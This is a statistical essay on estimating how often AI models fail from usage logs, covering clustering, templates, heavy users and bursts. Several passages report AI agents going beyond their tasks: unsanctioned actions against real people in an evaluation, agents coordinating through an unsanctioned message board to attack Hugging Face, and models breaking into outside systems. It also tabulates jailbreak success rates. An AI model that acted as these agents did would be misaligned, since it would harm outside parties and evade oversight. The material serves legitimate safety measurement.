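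A thinned sample needs no adjustment for estimating the failure rate in the same month's traffic, because it is a random sample of that traffic. Williams and colleagues relied on this when they checked for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4. They sampled about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and, if the draws are independent, would have only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They stated the hypothesis only for the rate in those two weeks, because random sampling from those weeks cannot justify a broader claim.

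### Causes that a whole period shares

If a faulty search tool raised everyone's failure rate in March, thinning a sample from that month cannot remove the fault's effect, because it affected all the traffic the developer could sample.

In *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019) use this kind of shared cause to challenge the view that only sampling and assignment matter. In their example, a lottery picks individual farming households to receive cash grants, and the villages in the trial are the whole population of interest. On the view of Abadie and colleagues, the analyst wouldn't need to cluster. Deeb and de Chaisemartin object that the weather is also random. The ordinary standard error describes the uncertainty about the grants' effect in the weather that occurred, while clustering by village also allows for the different weather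 each village might have had.

Clustering can change a study's conclusions. In a study of rainfall insurance in 37 Indian villages, two treatments had significantly raised the number of farmers who bought insurance. When Deeb and de Chaisemartin clustered by village, only one effect remained significant. But clustering can't account for conditions that no village experienced. If no region has a drought during a trial, the results don't show whether the treatment would work in one.

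Rosenzweig and Udry's *External Validity in a Stochastic World* (2019) combines estimates of how farm returns depend on rain with long rainfall records from Ghana and India. In both countries, an estimate from a single year had only a 5 percent chance of being within 30 percentage points of the expected rate of return. Comparing 75 Ghanaian villages in the same year didn't solve the problem, because comparing rain across villages gave different results from comparing it across years. One possible reason is that villages with more rain were also richer. In a usage log, differences between users in March may similarly be a poor guide to differences between March and other months. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2018) conclude from economic models that when people are exposed to the same shocks, estimation requires data over time as well as across people.

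For a usage log, the limit is easy to derive. Suppose that n sessions are spread equally over T periods, and that each period's failure rate is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let σ² be the variance of one session's score, and ρₜ the correlation between two sessions in the same period. Each score is the long-run failure rate plus a period effect with variance ρₜσ² and a session effect with variance (1 − ρₜ)σ². The average score contains T independent period effects and n independent session effects, so its variance is

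Var = σ² [ρₜ/T + (1 − ρₜ)/n].

Dividing σ² by this variance gives

effective sample size = 1 / [ρₜ/T + (1 − ρₜ)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but the first stays the same, so the effective sample size cannot exceed T/ρₜ. This is the familiar limit for growing clusters, with periods as the clusters. A developer can raise the limit only by collecting data from more periods.

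The 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations came from two weeks. If these count as two independent periods (T = 2) and ρₜ is 0.001, a value chosen purely for illustration, the effective sample size is about 1,994. Seven billion conversations from the same two weeks would raise it only to 2,000. If something affected both weeks alike, such as the season or a tool that was faulty throughout, T is closer to 1 and the ceiling is closer to 1,000.

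For a rare failure, though, a ρₜ of 0.001 implies that the rate varies greatly between periods. If the average rate is 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation would be ten times the average. If the standard deviation is only half the average, ρₜ is 0.0000025, and the ceiling for two weeks is 800,000 sessions, which contain only eight failures on average.

The number of failures at the ceiling doesn't depend on how rare failures are. If c is the standard deviation of the rate between periods divided by its average, ρₜ is about c²p, so T/ρₜ sessions contain about T/c² failures. With two periods and c = 0.5, even unlimited sessions estimate the long-run rate no more precisely than a sample with eight independent failures would, so the standard error is at least about 35 percent of the rate. Williams and colleagues compared weeks within a deployment and found that rates changed.

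Spreading the same sampling effort over more time can therefore greatly increase the effective sample size. With ρₜ at 0.001, 70,000 sessions from 52 independent weeks have an effective sample size of about 30,000, which is fifteen times that of the 700,000 sessions from two weeks.

That calculation is for the average over many periods. A developer who wants to predict next month's rate may do better with recent data, because conditions change. Williams and colleagues initially replayed conversations from long time windows, hoping for broader coverage and less sensitivity to the season. Their later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts, but system prompts changed during the same weeks, which makes that evidence hard to interpret.

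### When a large enough log covers everything

Williams and colleagues note that in practice, deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. They do expect it to approach full coverage "in the limit of infinite data", so they partly accept the objection that all this matters only for small logs, since billions of sessions would presumably include every kind of user and request, and with them every kind of failure.

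The objection is correct for questions about last month, provided that the log includes all the traffic. It may also be nearly correct for users. If almost everyone who will use a product next year is already in the log, q is close to 1, and uncertainty about new users adds little to the error. But the log contains none of next year's weeks. Past weeks can stand in for them only if there are enough past weeks and the coming year brings the same range of conditions.

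Suppose that two kinds of failure each occur once in 10 million sessions on average. The first is equally likely in any week. The second occurs only under a condition that arises in one week out of 50, and in those weeks it occurs once in 200,000 sessions. A developer who collected 100 million sessions from a single week would have a 0.005 percent chance of missing the first kind and a 98 percent chance of missing the second, and collecting more sessions from that week would hardly lower the 98 percent figure. If the developer collected the 100 million sessions over 150 independent weeks instead, the chance of missing the second kind would fall to about 5 percent.

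Collecting data for longer doesn't help with conditions that have never occurred. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. They warn that even this isn't enough if a new model has abilities that old conversations don't use. For example, a log collected before a model could send emails can't be used to estimate how often it would send one to the wrong person.

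## Repeated templates, shared system prompts and viral prompts

Many sessions in a usage log begin with the same text as other sessions. This can happen when people or scripts reuse a template, when an operator puts one system prompt before every session of its product, or when a prompt spreads among people who have no other connection. The same text tends to affect a model in the same way, so if one of these sessions contains a failure, the others are more likely to contain one too.

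### What repeated sessions share

A template has a fixed part and a part that changes. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of about a million conversations, gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their chats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that 15,589 conversations in a later release, WildChat-4.8M, open with the same instructions for translating a recipe from English into French. A failure caused by those instructions will recur in many of the conversations, so ρ is high. If the failure instead depends on an unusual ingredient, the conversations are close to independent, however much text they share.

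A system prompt affects every conversation in a product, whatever the user asks about. The most common opening in WildChat-4.8M, found in 200,698 conversations, appears to be a system prompt. It tells the model that it is an AI named Zexy, chatting in a group for the game Blockman Go, and instructs it to answer playfully with emoji. That instruction could lead the model to joke with any distressed user of the product. Users are mostly nested within operators here, so clustering by operator also captures the correlation between one user's sessions.

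Many people send a viral prompt, such as "how many r's are in strawberry", with identical wording and often in the same week, since each person who posts about it may lead others to try it. If the model tends to get the prompt wrong, ρ is close to the prompt's elicitation probability. These clusters cross both users and operators, because one person sends many different prompts and people send the same prompt through many products.

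Different users can also use the same template. Zhao and colleagues counted seven jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that people had copied from the internet. They considered an attempt successful if either of two automated classifiers flagged the answer as toxic.

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
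| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

These rates imply about 5,100 successful attempts, each of which counts as a failure. How much evidence these failures give about future logs, in which other jailbreaks will circulate, depends on the choice of clusters. For rare failures, the design effect is roughly the average number of failures in the cluster containing a randomly chosen failure. If each user is a cluster, the design effect is about 7.5, assuming that nobody used two of the jailbreaks and that each jailbreak's successes were spread evenly over its users. The 5,100 failures are then equivalent to about 680 independent ones. If each jailbreak is a cluster, the design effect is about 1,500, and the failures are equivalent to between three and four independent ones.

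When clusters are nested, an analyst can use the largest grouping and ignore the smaller ones. When clusters cross, no single grouping contains all the dependent pairs of sessions. Analysts usually add the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by template, then subtract the variance clustered by combinations of user and template, because pairs that share both would otherwise count twice.

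Suppose a million sessions contain 100 failures. Ten users have five failures each, all with the same template, and an eleventh user has 50 failures with 50 different prompts. The sum of squared failure counts is 2,750 by user, 2,550 by template and 300 by combination of user and template. The ordinary standard error is 10 per million. If every cluster is small compared with the log, clustering by user gives a standard error of √2,750, or 52 per million, and clustering by template gives √2,550, or 50. Two-way clustering gives √(2,750 + 2,550 − 300), or 71 per million.

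### Duplication in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation "templated" if it is one of at least 100 conversations in the dataset with exactly the same first 500 characters. By this definition, WildChat-4.8M contains 774 templates, which account for 39 percent of its 3.2 million conversations. The ten most common account for more than 15 percent.

Their counts can be used to estimate a design effect. If each template is a cluster and every other conversation is its own cluster, the ratio Σm² / Σm is at least 21,000. The average templated cluster has about 1,600 conversations, but the Zexy prompt and a template for writing image prompts, with 145,547 conversations, contribute at least four fifths of the sum of squares.

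| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 145,000 |
| 0.01 | 211 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,051 | 3,000 |

The values of ρ are assumed, and using a single value for all templates is a simplification. For most kinds of failure, the answer would depend almost entirely on whether the two largest templates trigger it.

Clustering by user wouldn't have caught much of this repetition. WildChat has no accounts, so researchers identify users by an encoded form of their internet address. Nine of the ten most common templates appeared in spikes after September 2024, and during those spikes the share of conversations from previously active addresses fell sharply. Much of the scripted traffic therefore seems to have come from addresses new to the log, and an analyst who clustered by address would have treated those sessions as coming from unrelated users.

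Other researchers have measured duplication to delete it, with very different results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, removed conversations with identical content, then English conversations whose opening message contained any seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, also counted seven-word sequences but inspected the most frequent ones by hand to identify templates, one of which appeared in 81,196 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short word sequences two texts share.

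LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, contains a million conversations from a free service between April and August 2023. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed opening messages that occurred more than three times and those that shared their first or last 25 characters with another message.

| Collection | Rule | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | Identical conversations (Suh and colleagues) | 837,989 | 826,319 | 1.4% |
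| WildChat-1M, English | Templates found by hand (Naous and colleagues) | 478,498 | 384,336 | 20% |
| WildChat-1M, English | Frequent seven-word runs (Suh and colleagues) | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% |
| WildChat, full version | MinHash (*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*) | 990,000 | 520,000 | 47% |
| WildChat-4.8M | Identical conversations (Suh and colleagues) | 3,199,860 | 2,869,082 | 10% |
| WildChat-4.8M, English, without WildChat-1M | Frequent seven-word runs (Suh and colleagues) | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% |
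| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Repeats or same 25 characters (*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*) | 777,000 | 295,000 | 62% |

Naous et al. and Suh et al. started with almost the same English conversations and used the same statistic, yet one group removed 20 percent and the other 36 percent. An even looser rule for LMSYS-Chat-1M treats prompts as duplicates if their first 25 characters match, so "Write a short story about a dragon" and "Write a short story about my grandmother" would count as duplicates. *FactBench* (2024) started from 516,771 distinct English prompts in the same collection and removed 12.1 percent as duplicates, although it noted that some users had sent thousands of identical prompts.

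Under the seven-word rule, the newer WildChat conversations look about twice as repetitive as the older ones. Part of the difference may come from the rule, since a phrase reaches 100 occurrences more easily in a larger collection. But Hicke and Tomlinson, using a different definition, also found large increases in templated traffic after September 2024.

These percentages may not hold for a commercial product, because free, anonymous access attracts people who want to run scripts without paying. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat doesn't represent typical use.

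### Viral prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed 355,575 of these "battles" from May to December 2024. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. After reading examples, they decided to count two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7.

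About 75 percent of the prompts on a typical day had no duplicate on any earlier day. This share started at 100 percent, because the first day had no earlier prompts to match, then fell as prompts accumulated and settled between 70 and 80 percent.

Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1 percent of the data, or about 7,500 battles. Other repeats were prompts that people use to test new models. The share of new prompts dropped sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Many of the most common prompts that week were versions of "how many r's are in strawberry". Another common question was whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger.

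The third source was people who sent a prompt, voted, and then sent it again to a new pair of models. Dunlap and colleagues use the figure of 65 percent in two incompatible ways. They first write that 65 percent of prompts had been seen before, counting earlier prompts from the same day. They then write that removing a user's same-day repeats raises the share of unique prompts from 65 to 80 percent. The second meaning fits their other numbers better. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats, and roughly 60 percent of those are same-day repeats by one user, removing them leaves 65 unique prompts out of 79, or 82 percent, which is close to the 80 percent they report. If 65 of every 100 were repeats, the same calculation would give only 57 percent.

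Converting the share of new prompts into an effective sample size requires knowing how the repeats are grouped. Suppose 250,000 of one million prompts are repeated and ρ is 0.05. If the repeated prompts come in pairs, the design effect is about 1.01. If all 250,000 are the same prompt, the design effect is about 3,100.

The study describes visitors to a model-comparison site in 2024, many of whom came to test models. A product for writing emails would presumably receive fewer questions about strawberries. Even so, a viral prompt can account for most of the failures in a log while making up little of its traffic. Suppose a prompt accounts for 1 percent of sessions in one week of the year and the model gets it wrong half the time. A log from that week would contain 5,000 failures on that prompt per million sessions, while a log from any other week would contain none.

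### When every session shares one wording

If all the sessions in a log have the same system prompt, the log contains only one example of how a system prompt affects the failure rate. Only data from other wordings can reduce the error this causes, just as only data from other periods can reduce the error caused by a shared period. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a formula for tests of language models that divides the variance between wordings by the number of wordings, not the number of questions.

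As a result, an ordinary confidence interval becomes less reliable as the log grows. Suppose the average failure rate over many possible system prompts is 10 per million, with a standard deviation of 5 per million between prompts, and the log contains only one of them. The actual variance is the ordinary variance plus the full variance between prompts, so the actual standard error never falls below 5 per million. The table shows how often an ordinary 95 percent interval would contain the average rate, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

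| Sessions | Ordinary SE (per million) | Actual SE (per million) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2 | 5.9 | 70% |
| 10 million | 1.0 | 5.1 | 30% |
| 100 million | 0.3 | 5.0 | 10% |

Messing found the same pattern in simulations, where coverage worsened as the number of questions grew. An operator that will keep its current system prompt can ignore the extra error, but a model developer usually can't, because operators edit their system prompts and new operators write their own.

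Even a small effect of wording can matter in a large sample. Messing attributed only 0.5 percent of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, to wording. If all of that were a shift common to all questions, a test with one wording could never have an effective sample size above 1/0.005, or 200 questions. Messing describes such estimates as lower bounds because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases, which differ far less than the system prompts of different products do.

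The wording of a grader's instructions creates the same problem. In a test of safety classification, Messing had three language models grade 141 answers, using five versions of the grading instructions. The wording of the instructions accounted for 4 percent of the variance, while disagreement between the graders about particular answers accounted for 44 percent. Confidence intervals that ignored these sources of variance contained the true value 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for intervals that included them. If a developer uses one grader and one set of instructions for a million sessions, those sessions form a single cluster with respect to grading errors, even if the users and prompts are all different.

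### Finding clusters by text similarity

A log may record the user and operator for each session, but usually not which template the user copied. The analyst has to infer the template from the text and decide how similar two sessions must be to count as related.

For a clustered standard error, it is usually safer to make clusters too large than too small. Suppose a template has 100 sessions and a ρ of 0.05, so (m − 1)ρ is 4.95. If a loose threshold merges ten such unrelated templates, the new cluster has 1,000 sessions, but most of its pairs are uncorrelated. The average ρ falls to 0.00495, and the design effect stays the same because 999 × 0.00495 is also about 4.95. The standard error estimate does become noisier, because there are fewer clusters. A strict threshold that splits a template in two makes the standard error too small.

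*Would this change your answer?* (2026) limits duplicates in WildChat by grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group. This suits the paper's purpose of collecting varied prompts for experiments, but it would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate. If the Zexy prompt caused a failure once in 1,000 conversations, its 200,698 conversations would contain about 200 failures, but a random sample of five conversations would contain none 99.5 percent of the time. Counting each kept conversation about 40,000 times would restore the template's share of traffic and correct the average, but it couldn't recover the evidence in the deleted conversations.

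Text similarity is also only a proxy for whether sessions fail together. Ten people who ask for the same dangerous recipe in ten languages may trigger the same failure even though their prompts share no words. Embeddings can detect some of these cases. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop, uses embeddings in a statistical model that doesn't need a fixed similarity threshold.

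The model treats the number of clusters as unknown. It draws a number from a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts, then divides the prompts into that many clusters by repeatedly joining the most similar ones. All prompts in a cluster have the same success probability, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The model weights each division by how well it fits the observed results, so divisions that group prompts with very different results get little weight. The overall rate is the average of the cluster rates, with equal weight for each cluster.

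Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They ran each prompt 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The mean absolute error on held-out prompts was 4 to 73 percent lower than with methods that ignored clusters, which overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. With one of the two embedding methods, the correction also narrowed the gap between the models on an attack that tries to make a model output terminal control codes. The uncorrected success rates were 31 percent for Mamba and 21 percent for Pythia, and the corrected rates were 26 and 24 percent.

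The gains are promising, but the tests were small, with 36 to 64 prompts in each set. They also favoured the method, because Llewellyn and colleagues divided each human-labelled cluster among the folds of their cross-validation. The model therefore mostly predicted results for prompts very similar to ones it had already seen, which is easier than doing so for a new template.

A developer would need to change two features of the model before using it to estimate a failure rate from a usage log. The model weights clusters equally, which would give the 200,698 Zexy conversations the same influence as one unusual question, so the weights would need to match each cluster's traffic. The model also averages only over the clusters it finds, without allowing for clusters missing from the data. This helps explain why its interval for Mamba in the control-code attack was 24 to 28 percent, much narrower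 than the ordinary interval of 22 to 40 percent, even though the model assumes fewer independent prompts. An interval for how often future templates will cause failures would also have to include the variation between clusters.

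## Heavy users and operators who run many sessions

The version of WildChat that Zhao and colleagues described contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 210,479 users. Both average about five conversations per address or user. With a ρ of 0.05, clusters of five have a design effect of only 1.2, so an analyst who knew only the averages might ignore clustering by user.

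But an average of five is consistent with almost any amount of dependence. If every address in WildChat had sent about five conversations, the effective sample size would be about 864,000. If one address had sent 835,050 conversations and every other address had sent one, the average would be the same, but the design effect would be about 33,500 and the effective sample size would be 31. The actual effective sample size is between these extremes and depends mostly on the heaviest users.

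A less extreme example shows how far the average can mislead. Suppose that in one month 500,000 people use a chatbot once each and another 1,000 people use it 500 times each. The log contains a million sessions from 501,000 users, or about two per user. With ρ at 0.05, a cluster size of two gives a design effect of 1.05 and an effective sample size of about 950,000. The formula for unequal clusters gives

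Σm² / Σm = (500,000 × 1² + 1,000 × 500²) / 1,000,000 = 250.5

DEFF = 1 + 249.5 × 0.05 ≈ 13.5

effective sample size = 1,000,000 / 13.5 ≈ 74,000.

Only the ρ among heavy users' sessions matters here, because a person with one session has no other session to correlate it with. Heavy users may well be more repetitive than most people, especially if they are scripts. If their ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would fall to about 8,000.

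### How skewed real use is

A few clients can send most of the API traffic, in which customers connect their own software to a model. *ServeGen* (2025) analysed 48 hours of requests from 2,412 clients of one service and found that 29 of them sent 90 percent of the requests. Even if those 29 were equally active, a randomly chosen request would come from a client that sends, on average, at least 2.8 percent of the traffic. For a long log of n requests, the design effect is at least about 0.028nρ, so the effective sample size cannot exceed about 1/(0.028ρ). If ρ, the correlation between requests from the same client, is 0.05, this limit is about 716, however many requests the clients send. If all 2,412 clients were equally active, the limit would be about 48,000.

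*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of traffic on a platform that hosts thousands of language models. The platform's 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests, an average of about 19,400 each, but most users sent relatively few and a few sent very many. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these heavy users may be automated applications, proxy services or agents rather than individuals. The timing of requests also suggests automation, since about half of users' repeat requests to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, faster than anyone can type.

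Both studies count requests, and one session can involve many requests, so sessions may be more or less skewed than requests. Consumer chatbot use is probably less skewed than API use because most people type their own messages, although the scripted traffic in WildChat is an exception.

An account is a rough stand-in for a user. A proxy service may send requests from thousands of people through one account, and those requests may have little in common. One person may also control many accounts, in which case clustering by account misses the correlation between that person's sessions on different accounts.

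A few large clients can also change the failure rate without any change to the model. *ServeGen* attributes most shifts in the traffic it studied to changes in how much the top clients sent. If one of those clients has a prompt that often triggers a failure, the overall rate will rise and fall with that client's share of the traffic.

### Keeping one session per user

A simple remedy is to keep only one randomly chosen session from each user. In the example, this leaves 501,000 sessions, each from a different person. If the users are independent, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is 501,000, nearly seven times that of the full log.

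Deleting half the data makes the estimate more precise because it removes most of the influence of the 1,000 heavy users. The ordinary failure rate gives every session equal weight, so those users determine half of it. An analyst could do slightly better by keeping every session and giving each heavy user about 19 times the weight of a light user. That would raise the effective sample size to about 519,000, so the 499,000 deleted sessions contain only as much information as about 18,000 independent ones.

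These gains depend on the assumption that heavy users' sessions contain failures as often, on average, as light users' sessions. A sample with one session per user estimates the per-user rate, which is the chance that a session from a randomly chosen user contains a failure. A developer who wants to predict the total number of failures needs the per-session rate, which differs from the per-user rate if failures are more or less common in heavy users' sessions.

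Suppose that light users' sessions fail at a rate of 10 per million and heavy users' sessions at 100 per million. Heavy users supply half of the log's one million sessions, so the log will contain about 5 failures from light users and 50 from heavy users, a rate of 55 per million. In a sample with one session per user, only 0.2 percent of the sessions come from heavy users, so the estimated rate would be about 10 per million, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

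The per-session rate can also be misleading. Suppose half the sessions come from heavy users that are scripts repeating a harmless prompt, and these sessions never fail, while light users' sessions fail at a rate of 10 per million. The rate across the full log will be 5 per million, which makes the chatbot look twice as safe as it is for people who type their own questions. A sample with one session per user would give a better estimate of the rate for those people.

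The analyst can recover the per-session rate from the smaller sample by counting each heavy user's session 500 times, but the estimate then depends heavily on 1,000 sessions. The table compares the three methods, assuming for simplicity that heavy and light users' scores have the same variance.

| Method | Rate it estimates | Effective sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, equal weight | Per session | 74,000 |
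| One session per user, equal weight | Per user | 501,000 |
| One session per user, weighted by use | Per session | 4,000 |

If heavy users may differ from light ones, a developer cannot estimate the per-session rate with the precision of 501,000 sessions, because half of all sessions come from heavy users and those 500,000 sessions are equivalent to only about 19,000 independent ones. The developer could report the groups separately, with an effective sample size of 500,000 for light users and about 19,000 for heavy users, so that readers can see that the evidence on heavy users is weaker.

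Williams and colleagues sampled messages uniformly, so a person who sent 500 messages had 500 times as much influence on the failure rates as a person who sent one. This weighting suits a forecast for ChatGPT's traffic as a whole, but it makes the rates a less reliable guide to what a typical user experiences.

### What counts as a trial when agents fail

An operator can start hundreds of agents on the same task, and the log records each agent's run as a separate session. The runs share instructions, tools and any mistakes in the set-up, and agents that can communicate may also influence each other. Incidents during cyber tests in 2026 show how much a failure rate can depend on what an analyst counts.

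The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single evaluation with seven models. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The 19 actions don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many opportunities for such actions there were. AISI says the actions weren't separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Counting by run, Mythos 5's rate is 21 percent. The 95 percent interval would be about 9 to 33 percent if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions behind that later agents found and used.

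All the runs also belonged to one evaluation. In some of them, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. An estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in cyber evaluations in general should treat each evaluation as one trial, and the report describes only one. The interval from 9 to 33 percent is much too narrow for that estimate. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

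METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

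About 58 percent of the agents on the board therefore joined the attack, but they made up at most a few percent of all the agents launched. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined. These figures don't show how often an agent would launch such an attack on its own, because the agents were reading each other's messages. One agent handed out a lot of the work. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to that agent.

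The whole group of agents is the closest thing to a trial when an analyst wants to know how often such attacks happen. Suppose a log of a million agent runs contains 700 failures, all from one attack. If the analyst treats the runs as independent, the failure rate is 700 per million, with a 95 percent interval of about 650 to 750. If the analyst counts the attack as one event and assumes such events occur independently, the 95 percent interval for the expected number of events in a log of this length is 0.025 to 5.6. At 700 failures per event, that interval is about 18 to 3,900 failures per million runs.

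Kish's formula gives the same design effect whether sessions fail for a shared reason or because they influence each other, but the cause matters for predicting failure rates in other settings. If a faulty set-up causes the failures, an agent with the same set-up should fail just as often when it runs alone. If agents lead each other to fail, the failure rate depends on how many run at once and whether they can communicate. A developer who tests agents one at a time would then underestimate the failure rate, even with many tests.

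In a review of cases where its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents across seven runs. It found no coordination between agents, but the incidents seem to have had shared causes. One incident consisted of four runs of the same evaluation, all of which attacked the same target. One outside partner built the evaluations for all seven runs, and in each case a misconfiguration left the model connected to the internet. An analyst could reasonably count seven runs, four incidents or one partner.

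The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, so the seven affected runs amount to one per 69 million. But the search was deliberately broad and included many transcripts in which the model probably had no opportunity to attack an outside system. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which the model might have had internet access. That search turned up six of the seven runs, a rate of one in 23,500.

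Repeating a scenario can show how consistently it triggers a failure. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. If such actions are rare in other scenarios, the correlation between repeats of this one is close to 0.8. In an estimate of the rate across scenarios, any number of repeats then counts as at most 1.25 (1/0.8) independent scenarios.

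### Privacy and the loss of clusters

An analyst can't cluster by user without knowing which sessions came from the same user, and developers often delete this information to protect privacy. Williams and colleagues' pipeline automatically removed account-linked identifiers before they analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Without them, 20 failures from one person look the same as 20 failures from 20 people. Williams and colleagues scored their main forecasts with a binomial likelihood, which treats the sampled conversations as independent.

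For most users, this probably did little harm, because the sample was spread so thinly across users. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. Williams and colleagues also left out API traffic, where a few customers can dominate.

The risk is greater when the population is small. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. If, for illustration, 3,000 employees had each contributed 40 runs, a ρ of 0.05 would give a design effect of about 3. The design effect would be higher if some employees used the agent far more than others, but measuring it would require knowing which runs came from the same employee.

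Public collections have the same problem. The published user count for LMSYS-Chat-1M gives an average number of conversations per user, but Nixon and colleagues list the collection as having no user identifiers, so outside researchers can't calculate its design effect by user. They add that some published traffic records omit identifiers that the original study used. Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations shared through public links on five platforms, but they give a user count only for Perplexity (17,305 conversations from 4,763 users).

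Without user identifiers, it can be hard even to count sessions. The records that Nixon and colleagues studied contain neither the text of the requests nor session labels. Each new request in a conversation usually repeats everything before it, so to reconstruct conversations they searched a user's ten most recent requests for one to the same model whose prompt and answer were short enough to fit inside the new prompt. Without user identifiers, they would have had to search the requests of thousands of other users, many of which would fit by chance.

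WildChat keeps encoded internet addresses and details of each user's browser. Zhao and colleagues warn that researchers could use these to link conversations from the same person. Such linking is a privacy risk, but clustered standard errors require it. The addresses are imperfect identifiers, as the scripted traffic from new addresses showed, and some changed during a conversation.

A developer can calculate a clustered standard error without keeping identifiers permanently. With users as the clusters (f failures and m sessions per user, and an overall failure rate of r), the sum in the formula for counts of failures expands to

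Σ(f − mr)² = Σf² − 2rΣfm + r²Σm².

The developer could replace each account name with a random code, grade the sessions, calculate the three sums and then delete the codes. Publishing the sums would let outsiders check the standard error without being able to link any two conversations. For a rare failure, Σf² is usually the only sum that affects the standard error much.

Another option is to draw one session per user before removing the identifiers, and to record with each session roughly how much that person uses the product. An analyst could then estimate the per-user rate and check whether heavy users fail more often, although the per-session rate would be imprecise.

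Either method works only while the developer still has the identifiers. If the developer discovers a new type of failure a year later, it can regrade the old conversations, but it can't calculate Σf² for the new failure without the codes. Deleting the codes every month also means a person who encounters failures in both March and April counts as two independent users.

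## Why high-stakes situations arrive in bursts

Sessions from unconnected users, on different products and templates, can still depend on one another because they happen at the same time. In the week after a celebrity's suicide, for example, more people than usual may want to talk about suicide, and that week's log will contain many such conversations. A burst is a short period in which far more sessions of one kind arrive than a constant rate would produce. High-stakes contexts are rare in ordinary weeks, so one burst can supply most of the high-stakes examples in a log.

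### Testing for bursts

The standard model of events without bursts is the Poisson process. Its events arrive at a constant average rate, and the number in one week doesn't help predict the number in another. If the average is μ events per week, the chance of exactly k events in a week is

e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Independent sessions with a rare outcome come very close to this pattern, because the binomial distribution approaches it as n grows and p shrinks.

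The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, but counts of events that cluster in time have a larger variance (*Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes*, 2017). An analyst can therefore test for bursts by dividing the variance of weekly counts by their mean. The table applies this test to two hypothetical logs, each with 100 conversations with suicidal users over ten weeks.

| Log | Conversations in each week | Mean | Variance | Variance-to-mean ratio |
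|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7, 13, 10, 6, 14, 9, 11, 12, 5, 13 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Bursty | 5, 4, 6, 5, 3, 50, 14, 5, 4, 4 | 10 | 207 | 20.7 |

If the conversations followed a Poisson process, the ratio would exceed 1.9 only about one time in 20 with ten weeks of data. With 52 weeks of data, it would exceed 1.35 about as often.

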